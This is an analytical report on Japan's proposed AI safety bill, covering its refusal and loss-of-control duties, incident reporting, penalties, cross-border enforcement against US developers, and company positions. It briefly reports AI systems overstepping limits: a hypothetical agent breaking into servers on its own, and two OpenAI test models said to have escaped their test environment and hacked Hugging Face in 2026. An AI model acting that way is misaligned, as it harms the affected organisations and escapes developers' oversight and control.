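According to IT之家, the bill would require companies to make their AI refuse questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to stop AI from exceeding its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers without anyone intending it. Jiji Press mentions only cyberattacks. The draft outline covered both kinds of danger, and its list of weapons included chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones.

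Refusals are easiest to justify when hardly anyone has a good reason to ask, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. They are harder to justify in cybersecurity, because a bank checking whether its payment system can be broken into asks a model much the same questions as a thief would. A law that made every model refuse such questions would deprive Japanese banks of the help they had sought from Mythos.

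User verification could solve this problem. Faisal reports that providers of AI with offensive cyber capabilities would have to verify their users and refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks. Anthropic could then let a bank's security team use Mythos and turn away an anonymous customer. But verifying a customer's identity doesn't prove that the customer owns the system it wants to test. A provider might also have to ask for proof of ownership, or limit the model to systems that the customer has registered in advance.

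It is unclear how many people would have to identify themselves. If the duty covered only specialized cybersecurity models, it would mostly affect companies that already have contracts with the developer. If it covered any model capable of an attack, it could reach everyone who uses ChatGPT, because general models are increasingly good at hacking. Faisal's brief description does not suggest that the government wants such a broad rule, but the bill will need wording that rules it out.

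The duty to prevent loss of control calls for different precautions, because an AI agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative has not been asked a malicious question that it could refuse. The developer has to limit what the agent can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it. The developer controls only part of this, because the customer decides which passwords and systems to give the agent. If a Japanese retailer gave an agent access to its suppliers' computers and the agent deleted their files, both the retailer and the developer might have contributed to the accident, but only the developer would have duties under the bill.

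No developer can guarantee that its model will always refuse, since users keep finding new ways around safeguards. The bill seems to allow for this. According to IT之家, the government would act when it judged a company's measures inadequate, so one failure would not automatically put the company in violation. Officials would have to decide how many failures, and how serious, make the measures inadequate. A developer should have a good defence if it fixed each weakness within a day, but not if it had known about one for months.

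### Reports and answers

AI companies would have to report serious incidents to the government. Faisal adds that some threats would be serious enough to reach the prime minister, which fits the prime minister's role as head of the AI Strategy Headquarters.

The reports of the bill outline do not define a serious incident or give a deadline for reporting one. California's law defines a critical safety incident and requires developers to report one within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is enough time to investigate, but it is far too long to wait for a warning. If Japan wants to stop criminals from using the same method on a second power company, it needs developers to send a short first report within a day or so and explain the incident later.

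A company can report only what it knows. A hospital whose computers have stopped working may never find out that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. The developer may have a record of the attacker's questions but not know that the attack succeeded. Unless somebody connects the attack to that record, there will be no report, and the developer will not have broken the law. Japan's other reporting systems could help. The privacy regulator already receives reports of data breaches, and officials could ask the main developers whether they had seen suspicious activity that matched an attack.

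To do this, officials would need the power to demand answers. The draft outline treated this power as separate from the duty to report incidents, and Faisal's statement that the bill would penalize false reporting implies that companies would have to give the government information in some form. The power would fill the gap in Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. If it covered likely harm as well as actual harm, as planned in the draft outline, officials could also ask about a weakness that a security researcher had found but no criminal had yet used.

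### From a request to a penalty

Together, the accounts suggest that a case would run roughly as follows:

1. Officials learn of a possible problem, from an incident report or in some other way, and demand information from the provider.
2. AISI tests the model and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If they seem not to be, officials can inspect the company's premises.
3. The government recommends specific improvements.
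4. If the company ignores the recommendation, the government can publish its name and order it to comply.
5. If the company disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

An order to improve a model must rest on evidence that the model is unsafe. AISI would supply that evidence but would have no power to punish anyone. The developer would know its own model much better and could produce its own tests showing that the model is safe. It could also challenge the order in a Japanese court, although under Japan's Administrative Case Litigation Act a lawsuit does not by itself suspend an order. AISI would therefore need to keep careful records and use methods that other experts could repeat. It already had fewer staff than its head wanted before this work was proposed.

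An inspection could provide better evidence than tests of the public model. Inspectors might find the developer's own safety tests, its records of misuse and employees' messages about a weakness. The American developers probably keep most of this in the United States, out of the inspectors' reach.

Being named publicly could be the first real consequence of refusing to cooperate. According to Faisal, the government could name companies that failed to comply with either a recommendation or an order. This would let it pressure a company before the company had disobeyed any legal command. Naming a company would also be faster than prosecuting it, which can take years. But a company that sincerely thought a recommendation was wrong would suffer for saying so, and the government should publish its reasons along with the name.

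The sequence is slow for an emergency. If criminals were using a chatbot to shut down one water company after another, the government would want the provider to block them the same day. Most providers would do so without an order, but if one refused, officials might lose several days recommending the change, waiting for an answer and then preparing an order. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company respond before it receives this kind of order, though officials can skip that step when the public interest is urgent. The privacy law goes further and allows an emergency order without a prior recommendation. Members of the working group raised emergency orders in October, but none of the three accounts of the bill outline mentions them.

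### Which breaches carry a penalty

Faisal reports that a business that disobeyed an order could be fined up to 100 million yen, and that individuals "found in violation" could go to prison for up to a year. Faisal does not specify the violation. According to the article's text, a penalty would follow a recommendation and an order, and false reporting would be a separate offence. The headline is less clear and gives the impression that breaking any of the rules could lead to prison.

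| Conduct | Reported consequence |
|---|---|
| Having inadequate safeguards | Inspection and recommendation, but no immediate penalty |
| Ignoring a recommendation | Public naming and an order |
| Disobeying an order | Fine of up to 100 million yen for a business, public naming, and probably up to one year's imprisonment for the individual responsible |
| Making a false report | A penalty of unknown size |
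| Failing to make a required report | A penalty under the draft outline, of unknown size |
| Refusing an inspection | Not reported |

The prison term probably applies to disobeying an order, because it does in the privacy law and the Information Distribution Platform Act. Both laws also set the same maximum company fine that Faisal gives for the bill, and this resemblance is the best reason to believe Faisal's figures.

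If the government follows those laws for reports too, the fines for false or missing reports will be much smaller. The privacy law's maximum is 500,000 yen, or about $3,000 at the exchange rate Faisal uses. A developer with something serious to hide might then pay the fine rather than comply, even though the bill grew out of companies' refusal to provide information. The government could prevent this by ordering the company to produce the report, if the law allows such an order, so that a second refusal would carry the larger penalty.

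Because the penalties include imprisonment, disobeying an order would be a crime, and the Cabinet Office could not impose the penalties itself. Prosecutors would have to prove the case in court and decide who in a large company was responsible for the refusal. That person may be a vice-president in San Francisco who has never worked in Japan. Employees in the Tokyo office would be much easier to prosecute, but they may have had no say in the decision.

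### Comparison with the EU and California

The thresholds and maximum fines for the EU and California in the table below match the comparison that the Cabinet Office gave the working group, as 日本時事新聞 reported it.

| | Japan's bill | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Undecided | 10²⁵ calculations in training | 10²⁶ calculations in training |
| Test of size or use | A certain number of users in Japan | None needed above the threshold | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
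| Maximum fine | 100 million yen (about $628,000) | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Imprisonment | Up to one year | None | None |
| Main ground for a fine | Disobeying an order | Breaking a duty in the law | Breaking a duty in the law |
| Who imposes the fine | A criminal court | The European Commission | A civil court, at the request of the state's attorney general |

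GPT-4 would be above the European threshold and well below the Californian one, according to the AI Strategy Team's 2024 figures. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so a Japanese threshold at the European level would include models that are no longer near the frontier. The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model does not pose that risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Japan could similarly use computation to decide which models AISI should examine, and then use the examination to decide which companies to designate.

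The Japanese fine is close to California's and far smaller than the EU's. The EU's percentage-based fine exceeds its fixed sum once a company's turnover passes 500 million euros, and all the American companies Japan has in mind have far higher turnover than that. California's limit applies to each violation, so a company that broke several duties could owe several million dollars. Japan might also be able to prosecute a company again, but only if it issued a second order and the company defied that too.

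OpenAI put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for the end of 2025. Anthropic gave a figure of $14 billion in February 2026. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so neither figure is a full year's sales, and both companies have grown since. They are good enough to show the scale:

| | Annualized revenue | 100 million yen as a share of it | Time needed to earn 100 million yen |
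|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 0.003% | About 17 minutes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.004% | About 24 minutes |

With the higher revenue of late 2026, the times would be even shorter. A European fine of 3% on sales of $20 billion would be $600 million, more than 900 times the Japanese maximum. A company with sales that high would be unlikely to change a product just to avoid a $628,000 fine, and the legal costs of disputing a Japanese order could easily exceed the fine.

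For a small Japanese developer, 100 million yen might pay ten engineers for a year. A flat maximum therefore weighs most on the companies that Japan wants to encourage. The working group's narrow scope reduces this problem, because few small companies would have both a dangerous enough model and enough users. Basing the penalty on a percentage of sales in Japan, as the smartphone competition law already does, would remove most of the problem. But that law's surcharge punishes conduct that earns a company money, such as charging app developers too much. Refusing to answer a question has no obvious connection with sales, so a fair percentage would be harder to set.

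Unlike the rest of the penalty, prison doesn't become trivial as a company grows. An executive who might be arrested on a visit to Tokyo has a personal reason to take an order seriously. Japan is unlikely to imprison anyone for a good-faith disagreement about how to train a model, so the threat is more credible when someone has lied to officials or refused to deal with them.

### What the government still has to settle

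Neither threshold has a number. IT之家 reported on 29 November that the government would settle the detailed criteria later, and it may leave them out of the bill. Japanese laws that designate large companies usually leave the figures to a cabinet order, which ministers can change without going back to the Diet. For example, a cabinet order set the smartphone law's threshold at 40 million monthly users in Japan. A cabinet order would be useful for AI, since any measure of capability will soon be out of date, but the Diet would then vote on the bill without knowing exactly which companies it covered.

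The user threshold will have to be much lower than the smartphone law's. A threshold of 40 million could exclude even the most popular chatbots, while one of a few hundred thousand could cover companies that have never considered Japanese law. The right number also depends on the test's purpose. Misuse doesn't require a large audience, because one capable user is enough to attack a power company. Having many users in Japan is mainly evidence that a provider does business there and can reasonably expect to follow Japan's rules.

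The government has also said little about how it would protect trade secrets. Some of the information Japan would want is dangerous as well as valuable. A good incident report would explain how a criminal got past a model's safeguards, and another criminal could copy the method. Japanese civil servants already have a legal duty of confidentiality, and the law on access to government documents has an exemption for business secrets. The bill might add rules on which agencies can see a report and how long they can keep it. It should also cover AISI's outside experts, some of whom might work for a developer's competitors, now or later.

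The working group wanted Japan to match its rules to foreign ones, and a common form for incident reports would be a simple place to start. The definitions will be harder to match, because the EU and California already differ on which models to cover and Japan wants to add its own test.

Faisal reports that the government plans to submit the bill during the Diet's 2027 ordinary session. In 2025 the cabinet adopted the original AI bill on 28 February, and the Diet passed it exactly three months later. At the same pace, a bill adopted by mid-March 2027 would pass just before the session ended in June. If the cabinet adopted it much later, the Diet might have to extend the session or carry the bill over.

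The start date is also undecided. The original Act was fully in force about three months after it passed, but it placed hardly any enforceable duties on companies. The smartphone law, which did impose such duties, took a year and a half. The 2026 amendment to the privacy law allows up to two years. If the Diet passed the AI bill in June 2027, companies might have to comply as early as that September or as late as the middle of 2029. The longer period would give AISI time to hire and companies time to prepare, but the government began this review because it feared attacks that were already happening. The government could bring the duty to report incidents into force first, since that needs less preparation than deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

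## Whether Japan could enforce the bill against a company in the United States

If the Diet passed the bill, Japan would not need anyone's permission to order an American developer to hand over information or change its model. Making the company obey would be harder, because its records, the people in charge and most of its money would be in the United States.

### A hypothetical case

This hypothetical case assumes the bill becomes law roughly as outlined. A criminal uses a chatbot to find a flaw in an Osaka hospital's computers, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. The hospital cancels operations and turns ambulances away. Police find signs on a suspect's laptop that the attacker used a chatbot made by a San Francisco company that the government has already designated under the law. The company's Japanese subsidiary has 50 employees in Tokyo, who sell and support the product.

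The Cabinet Office asks the American company for the attacker's conversations with the chatbot, the results of its safety tests and an account of what it has changed since the attack. The company refuses, saying that the conversations are private and that the test results would help other criminals and its competitors.

| Step | What Japan can do alone | What needs American help |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the demand | Deliver it to an authorized person in Japan, or post a public notice if the law allows | Formal delivery through US authorities |
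| Inspecting the Tokyo office | Enter, question staff and examine documents there | Compelling access to files on American servers |
| Obtaining records in California | Accept what the company volunteers | Any compulsion |
| Issuing an order | Issue and publicize it | Giving it legal force in the United States |
| Prosecuting the company | Try it, if the court can deliver the indictment in Japan | Delivering the indictment in the United States |
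| Prosecuting an executive | Arrest them if they come to Japan | Extradition, which is very unlikely for this offence |
| Collecting the fine | Seize the company's money and property in Japan | Seizing anything in the United States, which a court would probably refuse |

### Why the law would cover the developer

Japan's legal basis for applying the bill to a US company is the harm to patients in Osaka. In a 2017 cartel ruling, Japan's Supreme Court in effect accepted that Japan may regulate conduct abroad because of its effects in Japan. The United States would struggle to object to this principle, since its own courts have applied US antitrust law to foreign cartels on the same basis since 1945.

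According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the current AI Promotion Act does not explicitly address foreign companies, although discussions in the Diet indicated that it should apply to them. With an express clause like the one in the working group's draft outline, the government would not have to argue in the hospital case that the law covers foreign companies.

The duty would fall on the company that supplies the chatbot, which is the American parent. The Japanese subsidiary is a separate legal person, so an order addressed to it would not bind its parent. It may also have no copy of the records and no right to demand them. The government could try to designate both companies, as the Fair Trade Commission did with Apple and iTunes K.K. under the smartphone law. The subsidiary would then also have to answer, but it could provide only the information it had.

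### Serving the demand

Japan can send a voluntary request by email, but it has to deliver a demand that carries a penalty in a way that a Japanese court would accept. Otherwise, the company can later argue that it never received the demand. Delivery is easiest in Tokyo, if the American company has authorized someone there to accept it. A Japanese subsidiary does not have that authority merely because it shares its parent's name.

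Otherwise officials have to send the demand abroad, usually through a Japanese consulate or the other country's authorities. Japan has traditionally held that delivering a binding order in another country is an exercise of state power that needs that country's consent.

Under Japan's competition and privacy laws, a regulator that cannot deliver a document to a company abroad can post a public notice, which counts as delivery after six weeks. The Fair Trade Commission did this in 2008, when the mining company BHP Billiton would not accept a demand for information about its planned takeover of Rio Tinto. The AI bill would need a similar provision, and the published accounts do not mention one. Even with it, six weeks would be a long delay in an emergency, such as when a hospital is turning ambulances away.

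### Inspecting the Tokyo office

If the bill includes the inspection power that Faisal reports, Japan could inspect the subsidiary's office without help. Under most Japanese regulatory laws, inspectors cannot force their way in, but a company that refuses to admit them can face a penalty. The bill would have to cover the subsidiary's premises expressly, because the subsidiary is not the provider.

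In the hospital case, inspectors at the Tokyo office would probably find sales contracts, emails with headquarters and perhaps complaints from Japanese customers. The safety tests would be on the parent's servers. A Tokyo employee might be able to open them, but that would not settle whether Japanese officials could copy them. In 2021 Japan's Supreme Court accepted that police could copy data from a foreign server without going through the other government if the server was in a country that belonged to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and someone with lawful authority over the data freely agreed. The United States belongs to the convention, but in this case the developer does not agree. The developer could also cut off the Tokyo office's access when the inspectors arrived.

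Some records might be in Japan, because OpenAI has let some business customers store their data there since 2025. But a criminal is more likely to use an ordinary account, and the developer's own safety tests are not customer data.

### Obtaining records held in California

Japan and the United States help each other obtain evidence in criminal cases under a mutual legal assistance treaty. It came into force on 21 July 2006, according to the *Treaty between Japan and the United States of America*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The State Department explained in a report printed in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty with Japan* (2003) that American courts can issue subpoenas and search warrants to carry out a Japanese request.

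In the hospital case, breaking into the hospital's computers and demanding a ransom is a crime in both countries, but refusing to answer the Cabinet Office would be a crime only in Japan. The treaty lets the United States reject a request that requires a warrant or other compulsion if the conduct would not be criminal under American law. An American court could therefore make the developer hand over the attacker's conversations as evidence against the attacker, but the US government could refuse to compel anything for a case against the developer itself.

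The bill's reliance on indirect penalties adds to this problem. The treaty allows help with an administrative investigation only if it concerns suspected criminal conduct, and only on conditions the requested country thinks appropriate. The State Department gives the example of the US financial regulator investigating securities fraud. Inadequate safeguards would not be a crime under the bill, so the Cabinet Office would have no suspected crime by the developer to investigate until the developer had refused a binding demand.

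Officials could not count on using evidence from the attacker's case for this purpose either. If the United States asks, Japan must use the evidence only for the purpose stated in Japan's request, unless the United States agrees to another use. The police might therefore receive the conversations but be unable to share them with the officials examining the chatbot's safeguards.

The treaty also lets a country refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests. A developer whose model the US military used might ask the US government to invoke this exception. Before refusing, the US government would have to discuss with Japan whether it could help on certain conditions.

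This route is slow even when everyone cooperates. In 2013 a review group appointed by the US president found that foreign requests for evidence took about ten months on average. Evidence that arrives after ten months might still help convict the attacker, but it comes too late to stop a second attack.

Japan could also apply directly to an American court. Under a US federal statute, a court may order someone to produce documents for use in a proceeding before a foreign tribunal, including a criminal investigation before charges. The applicant need not show that the conduct would be a crime in the United States, but the judge has discretion to refuse. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2022 that the statute covers only governmental or intergovernmental bodies that adjudicate disputes, so a Cabinet Office team gathering facts about a chatbot may not qualify. Prosecutors preparing a criminal case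 would have a better chance.

American privacy law may protect the attacker's conversations as well. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages to give their contents directly to a foreign government. A developer could argue that this covers conversations with a chatbot, which might give it a legal reason to refuse. The United States can lift the restriction for countries that have signed a special data-sharing agreement with it, and Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. The Act gives the developer no similar reason to withhold its own safety tests.

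The two governments can also arrange to cooperate on a single case. In 1976, three decades before the treaty came into force, they agreed on procedures for sharing evidence about bribery by the American aircraft maker Lockheed (*Japan-United States*, 1976). An attack that killed patients might lead to similar cooperation, but only if the US government wanted to help Japan investigate an American company.

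### Prosecuting the company and its staff

The Cabinet Office would not need American help to order the company to disclose the test results or fix its safeguards. If the company ignored the order, prosecutors could bring a case in Japan.

Under Japanese law, a company can commit a crime only if a statute provides for it. Many regulatory statutes have a joint-punishment clause (*ryōbatsu kitei*), which lets a court fine the company as well as punish an officer or employee who commits an offence in the course of its business. The courts presume the company was careless in choosing or supervising the offender unless it proves otherwise. Japan's privacy law has such a clause, and the AI bill probably will too, because the reported penalties include prison for individuals and a fine for businesses.

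In the hospital case, the offender might be the general counsel in San Francisco who decided to reject the order. Prosecutors would have to show that the offence took place in Japan, unless the law expressly covered people abroad. They could argue that it took place in Tokyo because the company failed to deliver its answer there, where it was due, but an express provision would be safer.

Delivering the indictment may be a bigger obstacle. Under Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure, a prosecution lapses if the defendant does not receive the indictment within two months, and the court cannot give public notice instead. If the American company has registered in Japan under the Companies Act, the court can deliver the indictment to its representative there. If it has not, Japan may need help from the US government. The State Department's list of assistance under the treaty does not include delivering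 an indictment, although the two governments can agree on other kinds of help.

An executive who stayed in California would not face prison in Japan. The *Treaty on Extradition between the United States of America and Japan* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980) requires extradition only for offences that both countries punish by more than a year in prison. Defying a Japanese AI order is not a crime in the United States, and the bill's reported maximum sentence is one year.

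Traveling to Japan would be riskier, because police there can hold a suspect for up to 23 days before charging them. The time limit for bringing a prosecution also stops running while a suspect is abroad. The general counsel might therefore have to avoid Japan for years, which would make the job harder at a company with a Tokyo office.

### Collecting the fine

If a Japanese court convicted the company, an American court would be very unlikely to enforce the fine. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* explains that 38 states and the District of Columbia have adopted one of two uniform laws that let people who win money in a foreign court collect it locally. Both laws exclude fines and penalties. California has adopted the newer one. The other 12 states rely on earlier court decisions, and American courts have long refused to enforce foreign penalties under those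 too.

Legal 500 cites *Huntington v. Attrill*, an 1892 case in which the US Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish a wrong against the public from laws that compensate an injured person. A fine for defying the Cabinet Office is clearly a punishment. American courts do not want to enforce foreign governments' penalties, or to decide which ones deserve their support. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York refused to turn over $6.8 million to Brazil under a Brazilian penal judgment.

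The exceptions would not help Japan much. Some mutual legal assistance treaties provide for collecting fines. The treaty with Japan covers the proceeds of crime and the things used to commit it, but the State Department's list of what it covers does not mention fines. A US law from 2000 lets the attorney general ask a court to enforce certain foreign confiscation orders, but refusing to answer officials' questions produces no proceeds to confiscate.

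The hospital might have a better chance than the government of enforcing a claim in the United States. If it sued the developer in Japan and won compensation, an American court applying the uniform laws would presume that it should recognize the judgment. The developer could object that the Japanese court lacked jurisdiction over it by American standards, or that it had no fair chance to defend itself. But the hospital would first have to prove that the developer was legally responsible for what a criminal did with its chatbot. That is hard to prove, and nothing reported about the bill would make it easier.

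Japan could collect the fine from anything the American company owned in Japan. That includes its shares in a Japanese subsidiary, though not the subsidiary's own bank account. It also includes money that Japanese customers owe the American company under their contracts. A single large corporate customer might owe enough to cover the reported maximum fine of 100 million yen. Customers who pay in advance by credit card may owe nothing when officials try to collect.

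Japan could probably collect the fine from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic if it could obtain a conviction. Getting their records would be harder, because a company could pay the fine and still not give the Cabinet Office its safety tests.

### Other means of pressure

Japan could publicly name a company without going to court or finding assets to seize. The government may already have a weak form of this power. Clifford Chance's *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025) said that the original AI bill included a potential "name and shame" approach. Under the new bill, naming would follow a specific recommendation or order, so customers would know what the company had refused to do. Japanese banks and hospitals would find this hard to ignore. But a developer that had refused to hand over private conversations might present itself as protecting its users, and some of them would agree.

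The government could also use its position as a customer to press US developers to cooperate. In October 2025 the Digital Agency announced that civil servants would be able to use OpenAI's models through Gennai, the government's own AI service. Japanese ministries can suspend companies from bidding for contracts after misconduct, and the government could make cooperation with AI investigations a condition of future contracts. Trade treaties limit how far it could discriminate against foreign suppliers. Ministries also often buy models through a Japanese contractor or a cloud company, so suspending the developer might do little unless the ministry also told the contractor not to use the developer's models.

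Japan could also try to reach a US developer through its local partners. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and its partner in SB OAI Japan, and as a telephone company it deals regularly with the communications ministry. Officials could ask SoftBank to persuade OpenAI to answer. SoftBank would have no legal duty to do so, but like other Japanese companies, it would have reasons to take a ministry's request seriously. Anthropic has no partner in Japan that combines these roles.

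The most useful addition to the bill would be a requirement to name a domestic representative. Telecommunications law already has this requirement, but the draft outline of the AI law does not list it. In the hospital case, officials could deliver the Cabinet Office's demand to a representative within hours instead of spending weeks delivering it abroad. The representative would be more useful if it also had to keep some documents in Japan. Under the EU AI Act, the representative of a foreign developer of a general-purpose model must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years and provide it on request. Japan could require the same for safety tests. Conversations would remain a problem, because a representative could not keep copies of every user's conversations and should not be asked to.

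Blocking the chatbot would hurt the developer most, but it would also be the hardest measure to defend in law. Article 21 of Japan's constitution forbids censorship and protects the secrecy of communications, and telecommunications law makes violating that secrecy a crime. To block a website, an internet provider has to check which site each customer is trying to reach. Japanese providers have blocked images of child sexual abuse since 2011, on the grounds that the harm to the child is grave and immediate enough to justify the intrusion.

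The government tried to extend this reasoning to copyright in April 2018, when it encouraged providers to block three websites with pirated manga or anime. NTT's internet companies said they would, and a customer sued. An expert panel on a blocking law ended that autumn without agreement. Blocking a popular chatbot would be harder to justify than blocking a piracy site, because almost all its users use it lawfully, perhaps including the doctors in the hospital that was attacked. People could also get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

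An order to stop serving Japanese users would avoid the problem with secrecy, because the developer would be turning away its own customers. None of the reports about the bill mentions a power to issue one. Such an order would be a more serious threat than the fine, but the government could hardly use it without cutting off Japanese businesses that depend on the model.

### South Korea's domestic representative

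South Korea has gone further than Japan in giving itself a local contact at foreign developers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign AI company with no address or office there must name a domestic representative if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, or about $700 million.
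- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won.
- It had an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

The representative must have an address or office in Korea and is responsible for tasks such as submitting the results of the company's safety measures. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the Act treats the company as having broken it. This rule would help Japan in the hospital case, because the company could not blame a failure on its representative. The revenue tests would also help, because they work even when a company's users are hard to count.

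Korea's penalty is even smaller than the one planned in Japan. A company that fails to name a representative or disobeys a corrective order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Korean government announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year, and that during this grace period it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. As a result, the rule had not been tested against an uncooperative foreign developer by December 2026.

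Korea's older privacy law originally let foreign companies name almost anyone in Korea as their representative, and some chose firms that did little more than receive letters. In 2025 Korea began requiring companies with a Korean subsidiary to name that subsidiary. Japan could include the same requirement in its own law from the start. The American developer in the hospital case would then have to name its subsidiary with 50 employees rather than a law firm that only receives its mail.

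Korean politicians were trying to strengthen the AI Basic Act within months of its taking effect. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dealing with dangerous models and cyber threats. Another would make companies define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do. Korea had a way to contact foreign developers before it had detailed rules for the dangers that worry Japan. Japan is writing those rules first and does not yet have a reliable way to contact the developers.

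### Open-weight models

The hospital case becomes much harder if the attacker used an open-weight model on a personal computer. The developer would have no record of the conversations, because they never passed through its servers. Even if it cooperated fully, it could offer only its safety tests and an account of how it trained the model. If nobody knew who had developed the model, as members of the working group feared, officials could not request even this information.

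An order to fix the safeguards would also achieve little. The developer could publish a safer version, but it could not change or recall the copies people had already downloaded, and the attacker would have no reason to update. If someone else had retrained the model to remove its safeguards before the attacker downloaded it, the developer could fairly say that the model used in Osaka was not the one it had released.

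Japan could still act against some of the companies in between. A Japanese cloud company that offered the model as a service might count as a provider, and officials could inspect its offices and obtain its records. Officials could also ask websites that host the model's files to remove them, although the largest, Hugging Face, is American and copies would remain elsewhere. The police could pursue the attacker under ordinary criminal law.

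AISI could at least download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, then warn hospitals about the kinds of attack the model made easier. This would help Japanese hospitals more than an order that nobody could receive or obey, and it would not need the new penalties.

### The argument that the law would be symbolic

A sceptic could say that the law would bind only companies already willing to cooperate. An American developer that wanted to refuse could keep its records and decision-makers in California and treat the fine as a minor expense. Japan could then only ask again or complain in public, much as it can under the present AI Promotion Act.

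A British case supports this view. In October 2025 the regulator Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering an information request under British online safety law. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The British law expressly covers foreign services and lets Ofcom fine them for not answering such requests, which is roughly what Japan plans.

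4chan had little to lose in Britain, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and large customers in Japan, and their executives need to travel there. An Italian case is a closer comparison. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI had no office in the European Union at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. The regulator got this result without an American court, though it could threaten a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, far more than Japan is planning.

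A binding duty also makes it safer for a company to cooperate. A developer that volunteers information about a customer risks a lawsuit from that customer and criticism for helping a foreign government. A lawful order gives it a better justification, except where American law forbids the disclosure. An employee who wants to answer the Cabinet Office can also tell colleagues that refusing would be a crime in Japan, which it is not under the present Act.

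The reply is convincing for requests that a developer has little reason to resist, such as an incident report or a summary of its safety tests. It is weaker when Japan asks for information the company would fight hard to keep secret, such as the full details of how its safeguards work. It does not apply to a developer with no office, customers or reputation to protect in Japan. Such a developer could also decline to name a domestic representative.

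## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are likely to respond

None of the three companies appears to have commented publicly on the bill outline in the week after 27 November. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* quotes none of them. Any forecast therefore rests on their earlier statements and their behavior under other governments' rules. That record suggests all three will lobby over the details while officials write the bill, and then mostly comply. They are unlikely to defy the law openly, but they may well refuse particular requests.

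### Their public positions on regulation

Anthropic has supported reporting duties more consistently than it has supported government power to intervene. In July 2025 it proposed transparency rules that a state, a country or an international body could adopt. It warned that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because methods of testing models go out of date within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). By June 2026 it wanted much stronger government powers, including fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such fines could cost Anthropic far more than the 100 million yen reported for Japan's bill.

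In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that it was unusual for a company with Anthropic's reputation for safety to be on the defensive.

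The duties Anthropic endorsed before the working group in Tokyo a month later were mainly reporting duties, which it has also supported elsewhere. But Japanese officials could order a company to improve its safeguards without asking a court, and the company would have to sue to overturn the order. Under Anthropic's American bill, the government would have had to go to court. That bill concerned blocking a model, which is more drastic than ordering better safeguards. Anthropic might therefore accept a weaker check on officials in Japan, though its testimony does not commit it to welcoming such orders.

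OpenAI has changed its position more. In August 2025, while California was debating its disclosure law, SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor to oppose any AI rules that could drive start-ups out of the state. He also asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice as complying with state rules. A year later, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. 김 (2026) reports in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* that OpenAI now favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt the main safety standards first and Congress builds a national standard from them.

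An accident probably explains much of the change. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then proposed requiring developers to monitor models still in training or testing for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

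The Cabinet Office has not released OpenAI's paper for the working group, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company made the same proposal in Tokyo. If it did, it asked for something the published accounts of the bill do not clearly include. The two models that hacked Hugging Face were not yet on sale anywhere, so OpenAI might not have to report such an accident even if ChatGPT brought the company under the law. The unreleased paper could also be more cautious than OpenAI's public statements, because after the hack the company had an obvious reason to look cooperative in California.

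Google has been the most reluctant of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, and Google did not. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines, so signing it required little and is only weak evidence of how a company would treat a Japanese order.

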